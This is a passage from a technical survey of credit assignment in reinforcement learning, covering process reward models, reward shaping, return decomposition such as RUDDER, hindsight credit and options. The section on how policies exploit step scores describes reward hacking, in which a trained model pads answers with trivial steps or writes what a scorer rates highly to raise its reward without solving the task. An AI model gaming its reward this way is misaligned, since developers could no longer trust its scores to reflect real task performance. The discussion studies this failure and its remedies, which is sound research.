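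The two large reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They used the large process reward model instead of humans to label solutions, then trained small reward models on the same solutions with either a label for each step or one label per solution. Step labels worked better at every amount of data tested.

These experiments used the scores to select answers, not to train the model that wrote the solutions. Scoring is easier in this setting because a fixed model doesn't adapt to the scorer's errors. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, survey later work and find that process reward models often beat outcome reward models at selecting answers or guiding a search. This advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes work better.

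### Labels from rollouts

Human step labels are expensive, so many developers produce them automatically with *rollouts*. They stop a solution after a given step, have a model complete it several times, and count how many completions reach the right answer. If six out of eight do, the step gets a label of 0.75. Some methods instead label the step 1 if any completion succeeds.

A rollout label estimates the value of the partial solution for the model that completes it, not whether the step is correct. A strong model may notice and repair a wrong step, which then gets a high label, and a weak model may fail after a correct step, which then gets a low one. Liu, Xu and colleagues distinguish "value" labels from "correctness" labels because the two train reward models to predict different things.

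Like He and Li's estimates of a step's effect, these labels are noisy. With eight completions and a true success rate of one half, the standard deviation of a label is 0.18. OmegaPRM, one of the methods in the survey, saves computation by finding the first error with binary search. If a completion from the middle of a solution succeeds, the method looks for the error in the second half. Otherwise, it looks in the first half. For a solution of 16 steps, it tests about four positions instead of 16. The search relies on completions almost never succeeding after an error.

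### Why progress is a safer reward than value

When each step only adds text, the value after a step is also the step's Q-value for the model that does the rollouts. Jia and colleagues prove that a learner can go wrong by maximising the sum of such Q-values, even if they are exact, so the value after a step is not always a valid step reward. The advantage is valid for any reference policy, including a bad one.

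Their counterexample has two steps. The first choice leads to one of two rooms and earns nothing. The two actions in the second step earn 1 and 0 in room B, and 2/3 and 1/2 in room C. The best plan is to go to B and collect 1. The reference policy takes the worse action in either room, so its Q-value is 0 for going to B and 1/2 for going to C. The table shows the totals for each route when the learner takes the better action in the second step.

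| Route | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room B | $0 + 1 = 1$ | $0 + 1 = 1$ | $0 + 1 = 1$ |
| Room C | $0 + \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}$ | $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{7}{6}$ | $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{6} = \tfrac{2}{3}$ |

A learner that maximises the sum of Q-values goes to room C and loses a third of the possible reward. The sum counts some of the reward twice, because the Q-value of the first step already includes the reference policy's expected reward from the second.

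Advantages avoid this because they are a form of potential-based shaping. For a reference policy $\mu$ and no discounting, the advantage is on average

$$A^\mu(s,a) = r + V^\mu(s') - V^\mu(s),$$

which is the original reward plus a bonus with $V^\mu$ as the potential. The values cancel along the way, so the expected sum of advantages for any policy is its true expected return minus that of the reference policy. In the example, the reference policy earns 0, so the last column of the table matches the true rewards exactly.

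The guarantee weakens when the advantages are only estimates. Jia and colleagues bound the loss from estimation errors by

$$2H\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the estimated advantages, and $C$ is a coverage coefficient that now has to cover every policy. (Their theorem leaves $\varepsilon$ outside the square root, but the proof puts it inside.) With ten steps, $C = 2$ and a typical error of 0.01 per step, the bound is 0.28 on a scale where a perfect attempt scores 1. Small errors in step rewards can thus add up to a large loss if the policy finds a way to collect them.

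Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, trained reward models to predict advantages. They call the reference policy a *prover* and reward a step for how much it raises the prover's chance of finishing correctly. In training, each step gets the credit

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\mu$ is the prover, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress. They don't add in the advantages of later steps. If they did, the sum would telescope, and the expected update would be the same for every prover. With only the step's own advantage, the prover can change the direction of learning, so the guarantee of potential-based shaping no longer applies.

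The choice of prover therefore matters. If the prover is the current policy, the credit is a larger multiple of the usual advantage plus a baseline, so it provides no new direction. A prover that always fails, or always succeeds, gives every step an advantage of zero. Setlur and colleagues suggest a prover that samples several answers from a base policy and keeps the best one. Suppose a step raises the base policy's chance of success from 10 to 20 per cent. With the best of four attempts, the chance rises from 34 to 59 per cent, an increase of 25 points instead of 10. With the best of 100, the step makes almost no difference because the chance is already close to 100 per cent.

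In their experiments, reinforcement learning with these rewards was five to six times as sample-efficient as with an outcome reward model, and accuracy was more than 6 per cent higher. Selecting answers by search was also over 8 per cent more accurate.

### How policies exploit step scores

DeepSeek tried process reward models for its reasoning model R1 and dropped them. Its 2025 report gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labelling doesn't scale. A learned scorer also leads to *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises its score without getting better at the task. Retraining the scorer to counter this takes more computation and complicates the training process. DeepSeek did find process reward models useful for ranking finished answers, but not useful enough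 to justify the extra computation in large-scale training.

Adding up step scores makes reward hacking easy. Suppose a scorer gives 0.9 to any correct-looking step, and a right final answer earns 1. A wrong solution can then earn an extra 1.8 by adding two trivial steps, such as restating the problem, which is more than it would gain by getting the answer right. As in the bicycle example, the policy is rewarded for steps that make no progress. If step scores are mostly negative, the policy can gain by stopping early instead.

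When selecting answers, Lightman and colleagues avoided this by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step is correct. Each probability is at most 1, so adding steps can never raise the product. *Stop Summation* (2025) applies a similar idea to training. It credits each step with the lowest score from that point on instead of the sum of those scores, so good steps can't compensate for a bad one. In its experiments, training with summed scores collapsed almost at once, while training with the minimum matched the performance of training on checked final answers in about 30 per cent as many training steps.

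Rewarding progress also removes the incentive to pad, because a trivial step leaves the value unchanged and gets no reward. But this is only safe if the last step uses the real outcome. If the developer rewards changes in the reward model's score and never subtracts the final score, the total depends on the model's score for the finished answer, so a fluent wrong answer can still receive a large bonus.

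*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to maximise an expression in four variables. The model assumed all four were equal and got 3/4, but the right answer is $(1+\sqrt5)/4$, or about 0.81. Each step looked sound, and the solution got a process score of 0.736.

PROGRS samples several answers to each problem and gives each one credit based on whether it is right compared with the others. It then adds a bonus based on the process score. For wrong answers, it first subtracts the average process score of all wrong answers to the same problem. That average was 0.643 in the example, so the bonus fell to 0.093. Wrong answers can still get different amounts of credit, but their bonuses average zero. If all the answers to a problem are wrong, only the process scores provide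 a signal.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and measured its accuracy on 500 competition problems:

| Training signal | Answers per problem in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 8 | 68.4% |
| Final answer only | 16 | 69.7% |
| With process scores, not centred | 8 | 67.8% |
| With process scores, centred on wrong answers | 8 | 74.9% |

Training with uncentred process scores gave slightly worse results than training without process scores. It also led to longer answers on four of the six test sets, which is consistent with the model learning to write what the scorer rates highly, but answers were slightly shorter on the other two.

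Rezaei Ravari and colleagues describe the centring as a baseline that reduces variance without changing the expected update. This is not quite right, because a baseline must apply to right and wrong answers alike. For a single choice with probability $p$ of being right, subtracting $b$ only from wrong answers changes the average update by

$$(1-p)(-p)(-b) = p\,(1-p)\,b,$$

which is the same as paying an extra reward of $b$ for a right answer. So some of the improvement may come simply from giving more weight to the final answer.

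PROGRS scores individual steps but averages the scores into one number, so every token in an answer gets the same credit. In a test with four answers per problem, it reached 74.1 per cent, while a version that gave each step its own reward reached 65.7. Both used the same kind of scorer, but they also processed the scores differently, so the finer credit may not explain the whole gap.

Results with a 7-billion-parameter model were mixed. PROGRS scored 81.5 per cent on the same 500 problems, compared with 77.3 for an outcome-only baseline, but on a set of shorter competition problems it scored 57.0 and the baseline scored 66.0. The comparisons match the number of sampled answers but not the total computation, which is higher with a process reward model because it has to score every answer.

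Other remedies change which answers the model learns from or where the step rewards come from. PROF, from 2025, discards answers on which the process and outcome scores disagree. PRL, from 2026, derives step rewards from the training objective and needs no compute-intensive search for labels. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues compare published results for the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model. On the 500 problems, PROGRS reached about 75 per cent, PROF 73.2 and PRL 71.0. On a set of university-level science problems, PROGRS scored lowest, at about 22 per cent, against 30.0 for PROF and 28.6 for PRL. The training set-ups differed, so these figures don't show which remedy is best.

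### Partial credit without a learned scorer

A developer can avoid a learned scorer if a program can check parts of the output against a reference answer. In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) trained models to call software tools, such as a function that books a cinema ticket. Each training example had a reference call with a tool name, parameter names and parameter values. The reward gave partial credit for matching each of these, scaled to a range from $-3$ to 3.

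For a tool call with two parameters, a response can earn one point for the tool name, one for the parameter names and one for each value. If one value is wrong, the response gets three of the four points, for a reward of $6 \times 3/4 - 3 = 1.5$. With all-or-nothing credit, the same response gets $-3$, as does a response that calls the wrong tool.

Qian and colleagues compared four versions of the reward. The strictest gave credit only if the entire set of calls matched the reference. The table shows overall accuracy on a standard test of tool use:

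| Credit for | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each matching name and value | 46.2% | 53.0% | 44.1% |
| Complete sets of names, and each value | 40.7% | 52.1% | 39.8% |
| Complete sets of parameters | 37.7% | 51.4% | 38.6% |
| Only a fully correct response | 36.7% | 51.4% | 36.0% |

Partial credit was best for all three models, but its advantage ranged from 1.6 to 9.5 percentage points, and the reasons for it also seem to differ. With all-or-nothing credit, the smallest model's accuracy on cases where none of the tools was relevant fell from 56 to 12 per cent. The Llama model did about as well as before on those cases but made many more mistakes in its tool calls.

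In all four versions, each response gets a single score, and all its tokens share the same credit. The experiment therefore varies only how much information a score gives, while the frequency of feedback and the size of the unit that gets credit stay fixed. In the ten-choice task, similarly, the number right gives more information than a yes-or-no score. The bonus for partly correct calls isn't potential-based, but only a fully correct response gets the maximum reward, so the best response stays the same. The fixed reference also limits reward hacking, because extra calls or parameters that don't match it earn nothing.

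## Return decomposition

Designers often have neither a reliable measure of progress nor a reference answer for checking parts of the output, but the learner can still work out step rewards from its own past attempts. *Return decomposition* splits the return of an attempt into one reward per step, and the learner trains on these rewards instead of the delayed score. The regression that Efroni and colleagues analysed does this with a table of rewards, while the methods below can handle tasks too large for a table.

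### Paying for changes in a prediction

The best-known method is RUDDER (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), designed for long delays in reward. A network processes finished attempts one step at a time and learns to predict the final return after every step. Each step's reward is the change in the prediction. A correction at the end adds the difference between the actual return and the last prediction.

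Suppose an attempt of five steps earns a return of 1:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted return | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | |
| Reward | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The rewards sum to 1. Step 3 receives half of the return immediately, although the score arrives two steps later. The 0.2 for step 1 includes whatever the network would have predicted before the attempt began. If the attempt had failed after the same predictions, the correction would have been $-1$.

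If the predictions are exact, the expected future reward is always zero. An expected return of 0.7 after step 3 means the later predictions also average 0.7, so their changes cancel out on average. The learner can then judge an action by averaging its immediate reward, without the noise of later steps. In the ten-choice task, exact predictions give the same credits as changes in value, except that the first choice also gets the starting value.

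The network's input has to be chosen carefully, because a state often records what happened earlier. If an agent picks up a key and later opens a door with it, every state in between shows that it has the key. The network could predict the return from the last state alone and never learn that picking up the key mattered. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". They avoid it by giving the network the differences between consecutive states. The key then appears in the input only when the agent picks it up, so the network has to remember that moment to predict the return.

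A long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries a memory from step to step, predicts the return. Its prediction tends to stay the same unless it stores something new, and consecutive predictions share much of their error, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A network that evaluated each state separately would make a slightly different error each time, and those differences would become false rewards.

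### When the predictor is wrong

The rewards in each attempt sum to its actual return, so each policy keeps its expected return and the best policy stays the best. This holds even if the predictor is poor, but it only protects a learner from the predictor's errors if the learner counts all later rewards. From any step onwards, the rewards and the correction sum to the actual return minus the previous prediction. As in potential-based shaping, that prediction is only a baseline, so the noise from later steps remains. To remove it, the learner has to rely on the immediate reward, and then the predictor's errors become bias. If the second prediction in the example had been 0.6 instead of 0.2, step 2 would have earned 0.4 and step 3 only 0.1. The sum would still be 1, but step 2 would have received most of the credit for step 3.

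For video games, Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore weight the redistributed rewards by how accurately the network predicts the return. They scale returns to a maximum of 10 and compare the network's last prediction with the actual return. An error of 1 halves the weight, and an error of 2 or more reduces it to zero, leaving only the original rewards.

### RUDDER in experiments

In one of the tasks Arjona-Medina and colleagues used to test RUDDER, only the first decision matters, and random events after it add noise to the final score. With a delay of 10 steps, RUDDER needed about 3,500 episodes to learn the right decision. Averaging complete returns took 10,900, and Q-learning with eligibility traces, which spread each update over earlier steps, took 66,100. With a delay of 35 steps, the numbers were about 3,900, 50,500 and 383,400. They suggest that RUDDER's advantage over averaging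 returns grows exponentially with the delay. Their figures don't show this, since the time for averaging grew less than sevenfold between delays of 10 and 50 steps.

RUDDER was also compared, on a second task, with potential-based shaping that used potentials derived from the same kind of redistribution. At a delay of 20 steps, RUDDER took about 1,050 episodes, and the fastest of nine shaping variants took 35,900. The comparison left out averaging of complete returns, which reportedly solves this task very fast.

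They also added RUDDER to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method, and trained both versions on 52 Atari games. RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games and plain PPO in 23. The first four games in the table are ones they selected for their delayed rewards:

| Game | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56.3 | 192 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
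| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Breakout | 430 | 352 |
| Qbert | 28,763 | 16,631 |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 |

They attribute most failures to the predictor, which learned slowly in Breakout, overfitted to the first levels of Qbert and produced false rewards in Hero. The scores average only three training runs per game, but the pattern is plausible because a second network adds little when rewards already arrive promptly, and it can still make errors.

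### Uniform and least-squares decomposition

*Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2020) divides each return equally among the steps of the attempt, then averages the shares that each state-action pair has received across attempts, without using a predictor. In the ten-choice task with random guessing, attempts score 5.5 on average when a particular choice is right and 4.5 when it is wrong. Divided among the ten steps, these averages give a right choice 0.55 and a wrong one 0.45.

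This ranks the options correctly, but the rewards no longer sum to the return. A perfect attempt earns 5.5 instead of 10. In other tasks, the averaging can change which policy is best. If the only reward comes at the end and all the data come from one policy, the average return after an action is that action's Q-value. In Jia and colleagues' two-room example, a learner that maximises a sum of Q-values can choose the wrong room. Uniform redistribution leads to the same mistake there if the recorded policy nearly always takes the worse action in both rooms. New attempts may not correct it, because most will go through the wrong room.

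Gangwani and colleagues keep updating the averages as the policy improves. On a 50-by-50 grid, their method produced useful rewards along the path to the goal. Rewards far from the path stayed imprecise, but this did little harm. They also tested the method on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with all rewards withheld until the end of each episode. The unmodified learning algorithm learned nothing useful, but with uniform redistribution it learned faster than two methods that trained an extra network.

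Least-squares decomposition instead fits step rewards whose sum matches each return. In the ten-choice task, it can recover every mark exactly from eleven suitably varied attempts. Uniform redistribution treats the other nine choices as noise, so after 100 attempts its estimate of the difference between a right and a wrong option still has a standard error of about 30 per cent. With only five attempts, however, least squares can fit the returns perfectly with many sets of step rewards, most of them useless. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* that this is usual in long tasks, which have far more steps than returns.

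Their method predicts the return from a random sample of $K$ of the $T$ steps in an attempt. It minimises

$$\Big(R - \frac{T}{K}\sum_{t \in I} \hat r(s_t, a_t)\Big)^2,$$

where $R$ is the return, $I$ the set of sampled steps and $\hat r$ the fitted reward. They prove that, on average, this equals the least-squares error plus a penalty on how much the rewards vary within an attempt:

$$T^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}(\hat r) \cdot \frac{1}{K}\left(1 - \frac{K-1}{T-1}\right).$$

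When $K = T$, the penalty disappears, leaving least squares, and when $K = 1$ the solution is uniform redistribution. In the ten-choice task with random guessing and unlimited data, the formula gives a right choice $K/10$ more reward than a wrong one. The difference is 0.1 for $K = 1$, 0.5 for $K = 5$ and the correct value of 1 for $K = 10$. A small $K$ adds bias by evening out the rewards, but it keeps the fit from producing extreme rewards when data are scarce.

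Ren and colleagues used $K = 64$ for MuJoCo episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Over 30 runs per task, their method generally learned faster and ended with better policies than RUDDER and uniform redistribution. It also beat a version without the penalty on most tasks, so accepting some bias helped. Raising $K$ above 64 made little difference except for the robot with the longest episodes. These tests favour decomposition because the final score was a sum of ordinary step rewards that the experimenters had withheld.

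### Steps that the data cannot tell apart

Mixing data from different policies can make two unrelated steps look connected. Suppose the score is 1 if choice A is right and 0 otherwise, and choice B has no effect on it. An early policy gets each choice right 20 per cent of the time, and a later one 80 per cent. Within each policy, the two choices are independent. In a dataset with equally many attempts from both policies, attempts with B right score 0.68 on average and those with B wrong score 0.32, because attempts with B right come mostly from the later policy. Uniform redistribution therefore rewards B even though it doesn't affect the score, and more data of the same kind won't correct this.

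Least squares avoids this bias by using the attempts in which only one of the two choices is right. These attempts are rare if the policies succeed 1 and 99 per cent of the time. With noisy scores, the variance of the least-squares estimate is then about 13 times what it would be if A and B were uncorrelated. If the two choices always match, no method can determine from these records which one matters. The penalty of Ren and colleagues would split the credit equally between them, while RUDDER would give it all to the first choice, since the second would not change the prediction.

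As in the regression of Efroni and colleagues, a wrong split of the return between two steps does harm only if a new policy can take one step without the other. The learner then needs attempts that include only one of the two steps, which it can get by exploring.

### Crediting actions in hindsight

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, ask how much more likely an action is once the outcome is known. For an action $a$ in state $s$ and a later outcome $u$, they estimate the ratio

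$$\frac{P(a \mid s, u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(u \mid s, a)}{P(u \mid s)}.$$

The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. A ratio of 1 means the action made no difference to the outcome, so the learner ignores the reward that came with it. A ratio above 1 means the action made the outcome more likely.

In the yes-or-no version of the ten-choice task with $p = 0.8$, the first choice was certainly right if the attempt was perfect, so its ratio is $1/0.8 = 1.25$. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by the chance of a perfect attempt gives $0.25 \times 0.107 = 0.027$, the same advantage as before. The method can also use one attempt to update every action in a state, including those the learner didn't take, because the ratio is defined for all of them.

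With exact ratios, the version that uses future states as outcomes is unbiased. Another version uses the whole return as the outcome and credits the chosen action with $(1 - \pi/h)R$, where $h$ is the action's probability given the return $R$. This version requires every possible return to be achievable after every action. The ten-choice task violates this requirement because a perfect score is impossible after a wrong choice, so a wrong first choice gets a credit of zero instead of $-0.107$.

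Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions on small tasks, averaging 100 runs. In one task, only the first action mattered and the rewards in between were noise. The version that uses future states was the most robust to this noise. The version that uses returns did about as well as the ordinary policy gradient, because the network had to model the noise too.

### Outcomes described in too much detail

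A future state can contain too much information to be a useful outcome. If the final state in the ten-choice task records all ten choices, each action the learner took has a probability of 1 given that state. The ratio then makes every choice look essential, even one that had no effect on the score.

*Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug et al., 2023) proves that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, hindsight credit based on states is identical to REINFORCE. A language model that treats the whole text so far as its state meets this condition. Less extreme cases have a similar problem, because a policy needs detailed states to act well, and almost any action changes some detail.

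Counterfactual contribution analysis uses the reward itself as the outcome, or a description of the object that produced it. The credit is the probability ratio minus 1, multiplied by the reward. This adds no bias if the ratios are exact and the outcome contains everything needed to predict the reward. For tasks with one decision at the start and one reward at the end, leaving out unnecessary detail provably never raises the variance. The variance is lowest when the outcome is just the reward, higher when it is the full state, and never above that of REINFORCE. Describing the object is still useful when different objects give the same reward, because the learner can then credit each one to the actions that led to it.

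They tested this in a task where an agent must pick up a key long before it reaches a door. As the distance between the key and the door grew, their method kept performing well, while hindsight credit based on states got worse.

In *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026) found that counterfactual contribution analysis can still learn slowly because it applies the ratio only to later rewards and credits immediate rewards as REINFORCE does. In their test, a learner decides at the start whether to take an umbrella, then receives random rewards for almost 50 steps. The right decision is worth 0.04 more than the wrong one, while the noise in the total reward has a standard deviation of about 0.7. The method learned slowly even with exact probabilities. Applying the ratio to immediate rewards as well made learning much faster. In a separate one-step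 task, the same change reduced the gradient's variance from 5.99 to 0.11.

Ramesh and colleagues still prefer ordinary value-based methods when informative feedback follows soon after an action. A hindsight network must also change as the policy changes. If a policy now picks the right option 90 per cent of the time instead of 50, the probability of that option given a particular outcome changes too. Developers therefore usually train such networks only on recent attempts.

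### Language models

For language models, the return is often a reward model's score for the complete answer. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) divides this score among the tokens in proportion to the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the model's internal calculations. If three tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and the score is 2, they receive rewards of 0.2, 1.4 and 0.4. The method needs no separate predictor, and the token rewards still add up to the original score.

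Attention weights are never negative, however, so every token's reward has the same sign as the score, and a mistake in a good answer still gets a positive reward. Attention also doesn't measure value. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), which uses attention in a model of future states, notes that a step can be important for prediction without having a high reward. It therefore uses attention only to guide how a reward function is fitted. *RED* (2024) also redistributes a whole-answer score over tokens, and it consistently improved on training with the single score in tests on question answering, summarisation and reducing harmful answers.

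*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses hindsight to refine the estimated value of each step without training a value network. Zhang cautions that such credit depends on the model that makes the judgement, and that knowing the outcome doesn't separate luck from a real contribution. For example, an agent's lucky guess at a password will look like an excellent step in hindsight.

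*GraphHCA* (2026) derives a simpler ratio for environments in which an action always has the same result. If the state contains everything relevant to later success, the hindsight ratio for success is the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. Hindsight credit then needs the same information as RUDDER, but uses the ratio of the two chances instead of their difference. In the yes-or-no version of the ten-choice task with $p = 0.8$, every right choice in an attempt without mistakes has a ratio of 1.25, while the change in predicted success grows from one choice to the next. *GraphHCA* uses the logarithm of the ratio as credit, which is 0.22 for each right choice. For a wrong choice it is minus infinity, so a learner needs a lower limit on credit.

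Another approach estimates what would have happened without part of an attempt. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Policy Optimization*, hide a passage of the model's reasoning and measure how far the probability of the answer drops. Tokens get more weight in training if hiding their passage causes a large drop. This needs no extra model, but it could miss an important calculation if a later sentence repeats the result, much as RUDDER's predictor could miss the key.

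*TRACER* (2026) combines a coarse and a fine signal for an agent that decides how much of each tool's output to keep in its context. If the agent later lacks information it needs, the method splits a penalty equally among the active tools. It also gives each tool separate credit, using a learned model to estimate the later harm from shortening that tool's output. The equal split doesn't depend on the model, so some signal remains even if the model is wrong.

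### Outcomes that are not sums

Suppose an agent saves a file in one of two formats and later chooses one of two programs to open it. The attempt succeeds if the program matches the format. When the agent guesses randomly, each format and each program succeeds half of the time. If the reward for opening the file depends only on the program, neither least squares nor uniform redistribution distinguishes between the options.

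A predictor that reads the whole attempt can solve this. Its prediction stays at 0.5 after the first choice, then rises to 1 or falls to 0 after the second. Least squares can also solve it if the state at the second choice includes the file's format. The yes-or-no score in the ten-choice task is less misleading, because each right choice raises the chance of success. But an additive fit to random guesses still badly underestimates a perfect attempt, as the pseudoinverse estimator did.

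### A policy that outgrows its predictor

Even a predictor that captures such interactions is accurate only for the policy that produced its training data. Suppose RUDDER's network learned the yes-or-no version of the task when the policy got each choice right half the time, and the policy has since improved to 90 per cent. After five right choices, the old network predicts a return of $0.5^5 = 0.031$, while the true expected return is now $0.9^5 = 0.59$. A mistake on the sixth choice should receive a penalty of 0.59, but the old network assigns only 0.031, about a nineteenth as much.

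The final correction doesn't fix this, because the old network predicts a return of zero after the mistake and the attempt earns zero. A learner that uses only immediate rewards will learn little from the mistake until the network has trained on newer attempts.

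## Options and other longer actions

Reward shaping and return decomposition help a learner divide credit among many small actions. Another approach is to use fewer, longer actions. A learner that makes ten decisions lasting ten steps each has ten choices to credit instead of 100, but it may be unable to switch actions when it needs to.

### Options

In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced the *option*, a longer action with three parts: the states where it can start, a policy that picks the individual actions while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. For a robot, "go to the door" could be an option that can start anywhere in the room, steers towards the door and stops there. An ordinary action can be treated as an option that always stops after one step.

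The learner picks an option, follows it until it stops and then picks another. If option $o$ starts in state $s_t$ and lasts $k$ steps, the learner moves its Q-value towards

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s_{t+k}, o').$$

This looks like an n-step return, except that $k$ is the length of the decision itself.

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and gives a reward of 1 at the end. All values start at zero, and the learner updates each value as it passes through. With one-step actions, the first attempt changes only the value of the last step, and the second also changes the value of the step before it. The first step's value doesn't change until the 100th attempt. With ten-step options, each attempt carries the reward back ten steps, so the first step's value changes on the tenth attempt. Options also accumulate less error. If there is no discounting and every update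 adds an error of 0.01, the first step's value ends up 1 too high with one-step actions and 0.1 too high with options.

The factor $\gamma^k$ keeps the two versions consistent. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value at the start is $0.99^{99} = 0.37$ in both. If the learner discounted each later option's value by $\gamma$ instead of $\gamma^{10}$, it would get 0.83 and favour long options for no good reason.

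Options can also rule out the best behaviour. Suppose a light shows which of two buttons to press, each right press earns one point, and the light changes halfway through every ten steps. A learner that picks a button at each step can earn 100 points in 100 steps. If its only options are to press one button or the other ten times in a row, it earns 50, however much it practises. An option that follows the light would earn all 100, because an option's policy can react at every step.

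### When options reduce regret

Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, analyse an optimistic learner that receives a fixed set of options. Its regret after $T$ steps is the regret from learning to use the options, plus

$$T\,(\rho^* - \rho^*_{\mathcal O}),$$

where $\rho^*$ is the best possible average reward per step and $\rho^*_{\mathcal O}$ is the best that the options allow. Practice doesn't reduce the second part. In the example with the light, it costs the learner half a point per step forever.

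The first part depends on how many decisions the learner makes and on the *diameter*, the expected time to get between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the fastest policy. Suppose the options allow the best average reward, there are no more options than ordinary actions, and no option can last longer than $T_{\max}$ steps. For large $T$, the regret bound with options, divided by the bound without them, is then at most about

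$$\left(\frac{D_{\mathcal O}}{D} + \frac{T_{\max}}{D\sqrt{S}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{n}{T}}.$$

Here $D$ is the diameter without options, $D_{\mathcal O}$ is the diameter with options, $S$ is the number of states, and $n$ is the number of options the learner has used. If options last ten steps on average, the square root is 0.32, so they reduce the bound unless they make some states much harder to reach. If there is no limit on how long an option can last, the bound with options eventually becomes larger than the bound without them. Fruit and Lazaric leave open whether this is a real weakness of options or a result of their proof.

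They test the theory on a square grid with $d$ cells on each side, where the learner moves to a target and then restarts in a random cell. Each option moves in one direction for up to $m$ steps and, away from the walls, is equally likely to stop after any number of steps from 1 to $m$. On a 100-by-100 grid, the ratio of the bounds is about 0.64 for $m = 7$ and rises above 1 once $m$ exceeds 20. The measured regret also falls at first as $m$ grows, then rises until options are worse than single steps. The best $m$ grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt d$.

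Options that always move exactly $m$ steps do much worse in theory. They still allow the best average reward, but the learner may not be able to reach a neighbouring cell without waiting for a random restart. The diameter becomes $1+m^2$ times as large, or 50 times for $m = 7$, and no value of $m$ meets the condition for options to help. Being able to stop early therefore matters for learning, even when the best policy would rarely do it.

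### Learning when to stop

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016), by Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Doina Precup, introduced a method that learns the options themselves. It uses policy gradients to train each option's policy and stopping probabilities, together with a policy that chooses among the options, and it needs no subgoals or extra rewards. After each step, it moves the value of the current option $o$ and the action just taken towards a target that *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) gives in essentially this form:

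$$r + \gamma\Big[(1-\beta)\,Q(s',o) + \beta \max_{o'} Q(s',o')\Big],$$

where $\beta$ is the probability that the option stops in the next state $s'$.

This formula gives the learner no reason to keep its options long. The maximum includes the current option, so stopping never lowers the target, and it raises the target whenever another option looks even slightly better. Noise in the value estimates often makes another option look better, so options tend to shrink to a single step. Alternatively, one option's policy can learn the whole task, and then switching brings no benefit. Both outcomes can earn the maximum reward, but they leave the learner with ordinary one-step decisions.

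In 2018, Harb, Bacon, Martin Klissarov and Precup proposed a *deliberation cost*, which charges the learner for switching. With a cost of $\eta$, stopping pays only if

$$\max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s',o) > \eta.$$

Suppose the light changes for five steps and then changes back. Switching buttons twice gains five points but incurs a penalty of $2\eta$, so the learner should switch only if $\eta$ is below 2.5. By choosing $\eta$, the designer explicitly penalizes fine-grained decisions. If each decision uses computing time that matters, the penalty is part of the goal. Otherwise, it is a bias that the designer accepts to get longer options.

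The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes another remedy, in which Harutyunyan and colleagues use one stopping rule for acting and another for learning. The learner can then run long options, which are more efficient, and use the same data to learn about shorter, more flexible ones.

### How long a time step should be

Many tasks have no natural smallest step, so the designer must also choose how finely to divide time. For measurements, Zhang and colleagues found that a fixed budget of $B$ has a best spacing $h$, because closer measurements reduce the bias but leave fewer trajectories. In their simplest case, a system drifts at random for a time $T$, and the cost at each moment is the square of its distance from the start. The mean squared error of the estimated total cost is then approximately

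$$\frac{\sigma^4T^2}{4}h^2 + \frac{\sigma^4T^5}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{hB},$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the random drift. Setting the derivative with respect to $h$ to zero gives the best spacing:

$$h^* \approx T\left(\frac{2}{3B}\right)^{1/3}.$$

For example, let $T$ and $\sigma$ both be 1, so the true expected cost is 0.5, and let the budget $B$ be 1,000 measurements. Ten measurements on each of 100 trajectories give a typical error of 0.07, compared with 0.18 for 100 measurements on each of ten trajectories and 0.25 for two on each of 500. At the best spacing, the mean squared error falls in proportion to $B^{-2/3}$, so eight times as much data reduces it to a quarter.

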